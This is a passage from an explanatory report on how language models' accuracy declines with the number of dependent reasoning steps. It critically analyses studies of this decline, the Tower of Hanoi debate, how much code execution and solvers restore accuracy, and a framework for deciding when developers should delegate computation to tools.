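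At a depth of 30, the constant part of the exponent is 0.60 and the growing part is 0.45, so the bound is exp(−1.05), or 35%. GPT-4o solved 34% of the puzzles at that depth. Multiplying the thirty factors without the approximation gives an even closer 33.8%.

The researchers fitted the two numbers in the formula to the same GPT-4o results, so this agreement shows that the formula describes the curve well but cannot show that the error rate rises for the reason they propose. The formula also describes chains with no errors, while the measured accuracy counts correct final answers, which a model can sometimes reach after recovering from a mistake. A rising error rate does fit the results better than a constant one, accounting for 89% of the variance rather than 71%, and a statistical test on the 5,000 individual puzzles also favoured a curve that bends downwards.

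### What makes the error rate rise

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens and draws information from them. They argue that as the chain gets longer, attention spreads over more tokens, so the model retrieves the current state less precisely and makes more mistakes.

In five open models, attention entropy, which measures how thinly attention spreads, rose with each step. Accuracy was lower where entropy was higher, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74, but both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The rise was also too small to account for the errors. Entropy grew by 0.023 bits per step from a typical level of 4.2 bits, or about 0.5%, while the error model requires growth of about 5% per step. The measured growth is therefore only about 11% of what the model requires.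 The researchers attribute the rest to weakening attention on the tokens that hold the state, which they did not measure.

They also cut the context window of Llama-3.3-70B, the amount of text it can take in, from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and its horizon barely changed. This shows that the window's total size is not what limits the model. The experiment is only a weak test of the attention theory, because the model's answers averaged about 1,400 tokens and would usually have fitted in the smallest window.

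#### Hard sub-steps

In *When More is Less* (2025, later at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues examine how finely a model should divide a problem. Using more steps makes each one easier and less likely to go wrong, but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Accuracy should therefore rise with the number of steps and then fall.

In one study, researchers trained small GPT-2 networks to add a series of numbers and controlled how many additions the model did in each written step. On problems with 24 additions, a network that used 5 steps got 96% right, one that used 12 steps got 89%, and one that used a step for each addition got 68%. For larger models, the best chain was shorter. On hard competition problems, the best solutions had about 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 4 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The Qwen2.5 results are harder to interpret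 than the GPT-2 results, because a solution may be long as a result of the model making a mistake and trying again.

In this account, the error in working out a sub-step depends on the sub-step's difficulty and the model's capability, but not on the earlier steps. Wu and colleagues also include a second kind of error, writing down the wrong sub-step to do next, which they assume becomes more likely as the whole problem gets longer.

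That assumption makes the two accounts very hard to tell apart from a plot of accuracy against depth. Suppose every step in a problem of d steps has the same error rate, 0.02 + 0.0005d. The chance of getting all d steps right is then at most exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²), the same bound as before. Guo and colleagues define their error rate by position in the chain but test it by comparing puzzles of different total depth, so their curve fits either account.

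The location of errors in a chain helps show whether the error rate depends on the chain's total length or on the model's position and history within it. Ramezanali and colleagues found that a mistake at an early step, such as step 5, was much more likely in an 80-step maze than in a 20-step maze, which supports an effect of total length. But in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, the model received one word at a time and accuracy still declined turn by turn, which supports an effect of position or history. Both effects probably exist, and their relative size may depend on whether the model can see the whole problem when it starts.

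#### Three interventions

Guo and colleagues use their other tool-free conditions to test whether the decline is a fixed limit. They contrast their account with a "preference" account, in which models could track the state but choose to reason too briefly. If the preference account were right, they argue, fine-tuning should add at least 5 points and encouragement more than 10. Guo and colleagues set these thresholds themselves. Wu and colleagues predicted neither, and their account does not depend on models being unwilling to write more. The results are useful, but each bears on a narrower question than whether the decline is a fixed limit.

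Encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points across the twelve models on puzzles deeper than 20. This is good evidence that the models were not simply stopping early because the prompt didn't ask for longer reasoning. It doesn't show whether the difficulty lies in attention or in hard sub-steps, since writing more would fix neither.

Giving models the correct length raised accuracy by only 3.6 to 6.9 points. Knowing the length helps a model that stops too early or wanders, so uncertainty about when to stop explains a small part of the failures. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 91.5% on the shallowest puzzles to 8.0% on the deepest.

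Fine-tuning added 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20, and Guo and colleagues treat this as their strongest evidence for a limit in the architecture. The effect depended strongly on depth:

| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B before | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 86.5% | 92.7% | +6.2 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | +3.7 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | +1.6 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | +0.4 |
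| Above 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | +0.2 |

The experiment used a single model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples. A larger model, more data or a different training method might give better results, as a different method did for unwritten steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* says in its plain-language summary that training models harder "does not repair it", but one small experiment can't support a claim that broad.

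The gains are also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. Guo and colleagues say that fine-tuning can lower the constant part of the error rate but not the part that grows. Lowering the constant part by δ multiplies accuracy at depth d by exp(δd), so the proportional gain should increase with depth. A cut large enough to produce the 6.2-point gain on shallow puzzles would have added at least 5 points at depths 21–30, but the measured gain was 1.6. Perhaps the training taught the model something that is useful only on short puzzles, or its errors depend on the length of the whole problem.

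#### Search difficulty and output limits

A model can also fail the permutation puzzle without losing track of the list. It has to find a sequence of swaps, which is a search problem unless it thinks of a systematic sorting method. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model planned badly or lost track of the list. The same ambiguity has caused much of the argument over language models and the Tower of Hanoi.

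Search probably plays a minor part in this paper's results. GPT-4o's horizon was 22 on the permutation puzzle, and Guo and colleagues found similar horizons on tasks in which the steps are given. It was 21 when the model simulated a simple machine that moves between numbered states, 23 when it evaluated a logic circuit and 19 when it traced a Python program. They classified 2,847 failed answers from all their tasks. In 35% the model had put an item in the wrong place, in 27% it had chosen a valid operation but carried it out wrongly, and in 21% it had declared success too early. Only 11% looped, which is the clearest sign of a failed search.

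In the puzzle, the number of swaps and the size of the state rise together, because deep puzzles need long lists. Specifying the order of eight items takes about 15 bits, and sixteen items about 44. The simulated machine helps separate the two effects, since it has at most 16 states, or 4 bits, however long the input is. Its horizon was nearly the same as the puzzle's, so state size does not seem to drive the decline in these tasks. However, results on the alliance task of Chapra and colleagues suggest that state size matters when each step can alter a large part of the state.

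Guo and colleagues capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, so some long answers may have been cut off. They did not record how often this happened overall, but they excluded only 12 of 2,880 sampled failures because of the cap or a timeout. GPT-4o's answers averaged about 1,850 tokens. The cap could have slightly lowered scores on the deepest puzzles, but it is unlikely to explain a decline that begins before a depth of 20.

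Self-conditioning has the cleanest experimental support of these explanations, because Sinha and colleagues changed the errors in the history and left the rest of the task alone. Guo and colleagues report compatible data, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. But self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it cannot explain why that mistake becomes more likely in a longer chain.

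### A horizon that does not match the scores

A horizon of 19 to 31 steps is easy to remember and reuse, so it is worth checking against the paper's other results. The table gives five models' horizons and their accuracy with free chain of thought on puzzles deeper than 20.

| Model | Horizon | Accuracy above depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 24.6% |
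| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 | 27.8% |
| o3-mini | 31 | 42.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 but a lower score than either. It solved 24.6% of the 3,500 test puzzles deeper than 20, or about 861. Of these puzzles, 1,500 have depths from 21 to 30. If Llama's accuracy crosses 50% at a depth of 28, it should have solved at least half of those 1,500, or 750. That leaves at most about 111 correct answers for the 2,000 deeper puzzles, or roughly 6%. GPT-4o solved 18% of those 2,000 despite its shorter horizon.

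With a horizon of 28, Llama's accuracy would have to drop from 50% at that depth to an average of 6% beyond 30, but the error model describes a smooth decline. Even its steepest curve for that horizon, with no constant error, would leave accuracy at about 23% on the deeper puzzles. Either something other than a gradually rising error rate takes over after 30 steps, or 28 is too high. A horizon of about 21 would fit Llama's score much better, judging by GPT-4o, which has a horizon of 22, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has a horizon of 20 and a score of 18.4%.

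Guo and colleagues report that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. They fitted this law to four open models, two small ones with horizons of 19 and 20 and two large ones with horizons of 28. They acknowledge that a law based on the number of parameters fits at least as well. If the two large models really have horizons in the low twenties, as their scores suggest, most of the growth that the law describes disappears. Training and the way a model reasons clearly matter too, because o3-mini has the longest horizon of all, even though the researchers describe it as smaller than o3.

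### How far the figures apply to current models

All twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran the OpenAI reasoning models at medium effort. A search of papers posted since June 2026 found none that measures this decline on the strongest models of late 2026. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the newest paper found, was posted in October and appears to use Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

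The best evidence that horizons have grown comes from Sinha and colleagues. They used a version of the dictionary task in which the model receives all the words at once and may reason before answering, and measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These are all far above 31, even though the required accuracy is stricter. But adding 2,176 numbers has a depth of only twelve, so a model's horizon on a chain like the running example could be much shorter.

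In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried out MD5, an algorithm that scrambles data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the one before. The paper presents this as evidence that compounding errors don't set a hard limit on chain length. However, the model had tools, so how long a chain it could complete without them remains unknown.

In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues say they would change their minds if an architecture held exact state past the horizon, or if a model without tools matched the accuracy of the solver condition. GPT-5's result on sums comes close to the second, but sums are easier to divide up than the permutation puzzle. Until somebody repeats the puzzle with current models, 19 to 31 steps is best read as what models of 2024 and 2025 could do on that kind of task. Current models probably stay accurate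 for more steps. A developer who needs the number for a particular model and task has to measure it by generating problems of increasing depth with known answers and finding where accuracy drops.

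## How much accuracy external execution restores

Guo and colleagues also ran their twelve models on the permutation puzzle with a ready-made solver. The prompt contained the starting list, the target list, the form of the call, and an instruction to verify and explain each step of the solution the model received. The solver found the swaps and kept track of the list, so the model only had to copy the two lists into the call and the sequence of swaps out of the result.

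### An exact solver on the permutation puzzle

On puzzles deeper than 20, the models got 76% to 94% right with the solver, against 17% to 42% with a free chain of thought. Each model gained between 52 and 61 percentage points. GPT-4o's results show how the gain grows with depth:

| Depth | Free chain of thought | With the solver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 94.2% | +6.7 |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% | +29.3 |
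| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% | +49.1 |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% | +63.6 |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% | +72.8 |
| Above 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% | +75.7 |

The average gain on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how deep its problems are. A developer whose users mostly pose problems of five or ten steps would gain much less than the 50 or 60 points that Guo and colleagues report for their deeper puzzles.

The solver is exact, so the remaining failures on deeper puzzles come from the interface between model and solver. Guo and colleagues attribute them to mistakes in formatting, parsing and transcription. The failure rate ranged from 6% for o3-mini to 24% for Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest model.

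Interface errors also explain why GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell from 94.2% to 82.3% as the puzzles got deeper. Deeper puzzles have longer lists to copy into the call and longer solutions to copy out, so the model has more to copy exactly. The decline amounts to losing roughly 0.3% of the correct answers for each extra swap. The prompt may have made this worse, because a model that tries to verify every step may redo the tracking without the solver and spoil a correct solution.

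Guo and colleagues found similar gains on their four other generated tasks, where the models reached 77% to 95% with the tool and 17% to 45% without it.

### Why this gain is an upper bound

Guo and colleagues describe the gap between the two conditions as an upper bound on the benefit of delegation, because they tested only an exact solver, which already contained the algorithm. A model with only a code interpreter must also choose a method and program it correctly, and it can fail at either.

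A simple program can solve the permutation puzzle by going through the list repeatedly and swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. This gives a shortest solution because each swap corrects exactly one out-of-order pair. The more obvious program is a much more complicated breadth-first search, which tries every list one swap away from the start, then every list two swaps away, and so on. Sixteen items have about 21 trillion possible orders, so a plain version of that search would run out of time or memory on deep puzzles. A model with a solver doesn't need to come up with the simpler program.

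The bound applies only to the models and puzzles in the experiment. A stronger model would probably solve more of the same puzzles without help, leaving less for a tool to recover, and might also make fewer interface errors.

### Software, web and database tasks

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sets of 500 problems from existing benchmarks, chosen because they require exact tracking of state. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

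| Problems | What the model has to track | Chain of thought | With a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs from SWE-Bench | Variables and objects across two or more files | 24–37% | 86–93% |
| Website tasks from WebArena | Shopping cart, forms and login over five or more steps | 21–33% | 84–91% |
| Database queries based on Spider | Columns and keys across three or more joined tables | 31–44% | 89–95% |

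These gains are about as large as those on the puzzle but much harder to interpret. A program that searches for a sequence of swaps cannot locate a bug in a web framework or complete an online purchase, and Guo and colleagues describe no other tool, so readers cannot tell how much of each task the tool did. The chain-of-thought scores suggest that state tracking is also difficult in realistic work, but the tool scores are poor evidence of how much a developer could gain from using a tool there.

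### Code that the model writes itself

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models a code interpreter but no ready-made algorithm. OOD (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data. The researchers first released the paper in February 2026 and have since revised it to include newer models.

The task is to recover a hidden rule from examples, one term at a time. Each term in the rule has a switch and a small set of data bits, and it fires when its switch is on and all of its data bits are 1. An example's label is 1 if an odd number of terms fire and 0 otherwise. The prompt lists the terms found so far and gives new examples in which the next term's switch is always on and all later switches are off. The model must name the next term's data bits.

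A small version has four data bits and uses two of them in each term. Suppose the first term uses bits 1 and 2, the second uses bits 2 and 3, and the model must find the third from these examples:

| Switches 1 and 2 | Data bits | Label | Contribution of the known terms | Did the third term fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| on, on | 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| off, on | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

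In the first example, the first term fires because its switch is on and bits 1 and 2 are both 1. That accounts for the label, so the third term does not fire. In the second example, the first term fires again but the label is 0, so the third term must fire too. In the third example, neither known term fires but the label is 1, so the third term must fire. Its bits must therefore be 1 in both of the last two examples, and only bits 1 and 4 are.

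A model that ignored the known terms would choose bits 1 and 3, which fit all three labels but are wrong. The researchers designed the task so that a model needs both the examples and the known terms to succeed. They also generate every rule at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen it before.

The full task has 12 data bits and uses three in each term. There are 220 ways to choose three bits from 12, so a guess is right about 0.45% of the time. Each prompt has 32 examples.

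Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth, but it doesn't count dependent steps. The examples are independent, and a model could combine the terms in pairs, as in a sum. The amount of exact work grows with depth. At depth 127, about half of the known switches are on in each example, so the model must check about 2,000 terms. If it makes mistakes at a constant rate, it must get fewer than about one in 3,000 checks wrong to have an even chance of making no mistakes.

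The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 at high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code | Sol 5.6, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 46 |

Server errors ended four of Sol's 50 requests with code at depth 255. Counting them as failures lowers its score to 88%, still far above 1%. All the requests without tools at the two larger depths finished, so failed requests cannot explain the collapse. The test covers only three depths, so it does not show where between 15 and 127 the collapse begins.

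The results without tools look much like an accumulation of small mistakes. Opus solved 6 of 10 problems at depth 15, where each problem takes about 240 checks. That corresponds to roughly one mistake in 470 checks. The same error rate would give a success rate of about 1% at depth 127, close to the 3 in 100 that Koplow and colleagues measured, though ten problems are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

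Both models did better with their own code than any of Guo and colleagues' models did on deep puzzles with a ready-made solver. The models are newer, which may have reduced interface errors, and the program is easy to write. It can remove the known terms' contribution from the 32 examples and test all 220 possible answers. When the right algorithm is harder to find, a model's own code may recover much less accuracy.

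The researchers also tested small Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, each in an "instruct" version that answers without extended reasoning and a "thinking" version that reasons first. Without tools, the smaller instruct model performed at chance even on the easiest problems, and the other three fell close to chance by depth 31.

With a sandbox and up to ten rounds of running and revising code, the 4-billion-parameter thinking model kept its accuracy high, and the larger thinking model became nearly perfect at the greater depths. The instruct models also improved, but their accuracy still fell with depth. At depth 127, the larger thinking model often needed only one tool call, while the smaller one needed several attempts to repair its code.

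In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, an article about the work, Galanti (2026) cautions that the task is deliberately narrow. Its designers chose it because they could block shortcuts and check every answer, so it does not show how often models collapse similarly on messier tasks. The article covers an earlier version of the study, which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on a handful of problems per setting. Without tools, those models also got worse with depth.

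### Whether running the code is what helps

Unlike an unaided model, a model with an interpreter writes its method in a precise form, which might help even if nothing ran the code. It also sees results and can revise its work. Two experiments separate these effects from the effect of execution.

In the first, Koplow and colleagues let the two Qwen3 thinking models solve a problem with 31 known terms using code. They left the conversation in place, including the successful program and its output, and told each model it could no longer run code. They then gave it new examples for the next term and allowed one answer and three revisions. The 4-billion-parameter model got 0.2% right on its first try and none after revising, and the 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4% throughout, so both performed at chance.

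The models had a working program and several chances to revise their answers, so neither the right method nor revision explains the gain on this task. Without an interpreter, a model would have had to carry out hundreds of checks in its own text to use the program, which it could not do before either. This control covered only the small models. Opus and Sol might have got further by working through a program by hand, at least when few terms were known.

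In the second experiment, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three ways of solving the same problems:

1. The model reasons in ordinary prose, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
2. The model writes a Python function, simulates it in prose and gives an answer.
3. A Python interpreter runs the function that the model wrote for the second method.

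The first two methods differ in how the model expresses its solution, but in both the model carries out the steps. The second and third use the same program, so only the execution differs. Without the second method, a comparison of prose with executed code would mix the effect of writing code with the effect of running it.

The benchmark has 40 tasks with answers that a program can check, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and hard optimisation problems. These tasks yield 1,113 problems, which Tong and colleagues ran three times on each of six models. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B and Codestral, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

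| Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 1,113 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Hard optimisation and route finding | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Tasks whose running time grows with the square of the input size | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Sorting, scheduling and similar tasks with faster algorithms | 68 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

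Simulating code was 0.15 percentage points more accurate than reasoning in prose (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), so the code format made no measurable difference. Executing the code was 31.6 points more accurate than reasoning in prose. In 33.1% of the runs, the program gave the right answer when the interpreter ran it, but the model got the wrong answer when simulating it. The reverse happened in 1.6%.

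The gap between execution and the other methods widened as Tong and colleagues made the problems harder, for example by using longer numbers in arithmetic. Execution also improved accuracy for every model. Executed code scored between 42% for Mixtral and 53% for Codestral, while the difference between simulated code and prose ranged from −1.2 to +0.8 points.

Six models failed every problem in the last row, more likely because the task was unclear or the answer format was strict than because the algorithm was too hard. Python can sort a list with a single command. These tasks and two other groups that scored zero under all three methods make up about a tenth of the problems, so the overall 48.8% probably understates what execution achieves on the rest.

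Running code does not guarantee a right answer. Of the programs that failed, 70% ran and returned a wrong result. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or exceeded the time limit.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether prose contains useful reasoning that code leaves out. They had models translate their programs back into prose and answer again from that translation. Accuracy was about the same as with the models' original prose. However, in a further test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translated reasoning scored 4.5 to 13.3 points lower, depending on how many sample translations the prompt contained. The translation may have lost something, or the original prose may have contained something the code did not. The difference is much smaller than the gain from execution.

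The six main models are small or old, so Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger ones on 350 of the problems. GPT-5.4 got 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. This is the same pattern as in the main models, but executed code gained only about 11 points over prose.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these percentages cover only 330, 158 and 138 of the 350 problems, apparently because the software could not read the other answers. If only the readable answers count, writing code helped a great deal even without running it. If the missing answers count as wrong, the scores fall to 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and prose does best. The Opus figures therefore cannot settle whether writing code helps when the code isn't run.

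A smaller gain for stronger models is expected if they can do more steps unaided, since fewer of the benchmark's problems are then too long for them. In Koplow and colleagues' results, the gain becomes very large again when the problems are long enough.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same distinction between knowing a procedure and carrying it out was central to a public argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

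Models had to list every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary models did, but their accuracy collapsed too. Near the collapse, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token limit left. The researchers read these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

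Critics replied that the test measured how much text a model could write. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that each move takes about eight tokens. The 8,191 moves for 13 disks would need about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds the output limit, so any model under that limit must fail at 13 or more disks.

This argument is sound for 13 disks or more, but it can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, candidate solutions for eight or more disks were almost always wrong. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens, and even 12 disks take about 33,000 tokens, which leaves room for the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning that Khan and colleagues estimate for moderately complex puzzles.

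Khan and colleagues' other explanation, accumulated error, fits the smaller puzzles much better. They calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. By the same calculation, an error rate of 1.2% per move leaves less than a 5% chance of completing the 255 moves that eight disks require. Error rates of about this size appeared in the maze and variable-tracking tests, so a model could fail at eight disks even if it understands the puzzle. A model may also decide that a very long list isn't worth writing out, which would explain why it reasons less on the largest puzzles.

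A reply by Lawsen (2025), which Khan and colleagues cite, also argued that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and a boat that holds three cannot take six or more pairs across. Lawsen also changed what the models were asked to produce, requesting a program that prints the moves for 15 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The reply reported that several models succeeded, though it ran only a small number of trials.

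This shows that the models could state a correct procedure for a puzzle far larger than those they failed to solve by hand. It is weaker evidence of their ability to work out a new method, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise that surely appeared many times in their training data. Apple's researchers had also found that giving models the algorithm in the prompt did not prevent the collapse, which fits the explanation that the models knew the procedure but could not reliably carry out every move themselves.

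Khan and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter and tested them on River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini failed every nontrivial puzzle and sometimes declared a solvable puzzle impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the versions with two to five pairs, usually by writing a breadth-first search.

The models differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Forty people and a boat can be arranged on the two banks in about two trillion ways, so a plain search is impractical and the models needed a better method. GPT-4o invented a plausible rule, ran it and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the failure, switched to a method that moves pairs together and solved the puzzle.

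Khan and colleagues describe individual conversations rather than success rates over many trials, so their results show only that such successes and failures happen. They also make the broader claim that the collapse in Apple's study comes from the restrictive interface rather than the limits of reasoning. This is only partly right, because GPT-4o had an interpreter and still failed by using the wrong method. A tool can remove the errors in a long list of moves, but the model still has to find a working method and recognize when a method fails.

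Apple's study showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long exact solutions, and that extra reasoning only delayed the failure. Its critics showed that a model that fails this way may still know how to solve the problem. The practical lesson for system builders is to ask the model for a program when the answer is a long sequence determined by simple rules.

### Mathematics problems

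The number of steps is only part of what makes a mathematics problem hard. School word problems usually need only a few steps, and Guo and colleagues do not expect the horizon they describe to limit accuracy on them. Harder competition problems may also need few steps, but the solver has to find the right idea first. An interpreter might therefore seem useful only for the calculations.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue formally that access to an interpreter strictly enlarges the set of solutions a model can realistically produce. As in the thirty-step example, a written solution gets longer as the number of steps grows, but a program does not. So for any limit on output length, some problems are too large to solve in text but can still be solved with a short program.

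The claim concerns which solutions are possible, but not how often a model will find them. To test that, Lin and Xu compared a model that used an interpreter with a text-only counterpart on difficult mathematics problems. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Extra attempts help a model that can solve a problem but often makes mistakes much more than one that almost never finds a solution, so pass@k helps to distinguish the two.

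The model with the interpreter did better on this measure, both on calculation-heavy problems and on problems that depend on abstract insight. The second gain does not follow from the formal argument about output length alone. One plausible reason for it is that code lets a model test an idea before relying on it. The model can enumerate small cases by brute force, look for a pattern and reject guesses that don't fit, even when the final proof or formula needs little computation.

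Shojaee and colleagues found a contrasting result when they used the same measure to compare models with and without extended reasoning. On the MATH-500 set of competition problems, the models without extended reasoning nearly caught up when they could spend the same total number of tokens on several attempts. Extra attempts can make up for some differences between models, but Lin and Xu's comparison suggests that they are a poor substitute for an interpreter. Lin and Xu's results do not separate the gain from exact calculation from the gain from testing ideas, so they cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy models lose to depth alone.

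## Deciding whether to delegate

Tools restore a great deal of accuracy on long exact computations and little on short ones, so a developer has to decide for each kind of request which route to take. Five questions cover the decision:

1. Can the developer write down the state, and the rule for each step, exactly? If not, a program has nothing definite to run.
2. How many dependent steps remain after removing shortcuts and parallel work, and how many exact operations must the model write out?
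3. How reliable must the answer be?
4. How often does the tool route give the right answer, counting interface errors?
5. What does each route cost in tokens, time and money?

The second answer gives an estimate of unaided accuracy, and the fourth gives accuracy with the tool. Delegation then pays when

value of a correct answer × (accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it) > extra cost of the tool

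The value of a right answer is how much better it is than a wrong one, including any damage the wrong answer would do. Delegation can take fewer resources than unaided reasoning, and then it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, split the same decision into need, utility and affordability. Need is whether the model falls short without the tool, utility is how much the tool changes its score, and affordability is whether that change is large enough to justify the call. Utility can't exceed the model's shortfall, so a model that gets 98% of a set of problems right unaided can gain at most two percentage points from any tool. If only a fixed number of calls is available, it is best to use them on the requests with the largest gains, which for serial computations are usually the deepest ones.

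### Writing down the state and the rule

The decay that Guo and colleagues describe applies to tasks with one correct state at each step, where any deviation is a failure. Their examples include tracing a program's variables, composing rotations and planning a database query over several tables. They predict no such decay for summaries, dialogue or creative writing, where many outputs are acceptable.

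Many requests combine exact computation with judgment. Suppose a customer asks what they still owe after five payments, one of them late, under a contract that allows a late fee after "reasonable notice". The model should first judge whether the company gave reasonable notice, since no exact rule settles that, and then pass the amounts, dates and any fee to a program to calculate the balance.

*Once Upon an Input* (2025) has the model rate each problem on ten criteria, such as how easily short deterministic code could express the solution, how cleanly the code could represent every variable, and how likely a first attempt is to run without debugging. A simple classifier then uses the ratings to choose between a chain of thought and a program.

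### Counting the steps

Depth is a property of the function being computed, not of the method used to compute it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors. One can estimate it by drawing an arrow from each intermediate result to every result that needs it, finding the longest path, and then looking for another method whose longest path is shorter.

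#### The running example

Applying the rule x → x² + 1 mod 1009 thirty times takes thirty steps, each of which depends on the one before. Combining tables could shorten this chain, but that doesn't help a model that has to write out its steps, so the useful count is thirty. The closest task in Guo and colleagues' set is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo a million, on which GPT-4o's horizon was 24 steps.

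A small change to the rule can create a shortcut. Applying x → 3x + 1 mod 1009 thirty times gives 3³⁰x + (3³⁰ − 1)/2 mod 1009, and computing 3³⁰ takes only seven multiplications. Compound interest at a fixed rate has a similar formula. But if the bank rounds the balance to the nearest cent every month, the formula is no longer exact, and the depth is again the number of months.

#### A sum

A model can sum a thousand numbers in ten rounds of parallel additions, but it still has to get all 999 additions right. If each addition has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the model gets the whole sum right only about 37% of the time.

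The second question therefore covers both the number of exact operations and the depth. The number of exact operations determines how many chances the model has to make a mistake. When the depth is low, a developer can divide the work among several calls and check the parts separately. Models without code failed the rule-finding task of Koplow and colleagues at large sizes, even though it also consisted largely of independent checks. A model can add five numbers unaided, but a program should add a column of a thousand, even though the depth is low.

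#### A code trace

Here the task is to say what value b has after this program runs:

```
a = 4
b = 7
c = a * 3
d = b - 2
e = c + d
if e > 15:
    b = e - d
```

The first two lines only set starting values. The lines for c and d don't depend on each other, so they count as one step. The line for e needs both and is the second step, the test is the third, and setting b to 12 is the fourth. The program has seven lines and a depth of four.

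If each pass through a loop uses a value from the pass before, the depth grows with the number of passes, so a three-line program can have a depth of thousands. The traces that Guo and colleagues generated had no loops, only 5 to 40 statements with three to eight variables, but GPT-4o's horizon on them was still only 19, its lowest on their five generated tasks.

#### A database query

A request for data from several tables involves two computations. One is running the query, where the database always does the work of matching rows across tables. The other is writing the query in SQL, the standard database language, which requires keeping track of which column in one table refers to which column in the next.

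One of Guo and colleagues' example queries links five tables, from customers through orders, order items and products to categories. This takes four joins, which fit into three rounds if some run in parallel, and the filters and totals add a few more steps, so by this count the depth is well under ten. Yet Guo and colleagues put GPT-4o's horizon on such queries at 21, although the queries average only 4.2 tables and 7.8 join conditions. They must be counting something finer than joins, so a developer can't safely compare a count of joins with that figure. Running a sample of real queries against a test database would give a much better estimate.

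### How far the horizon shrinks at stricter targets

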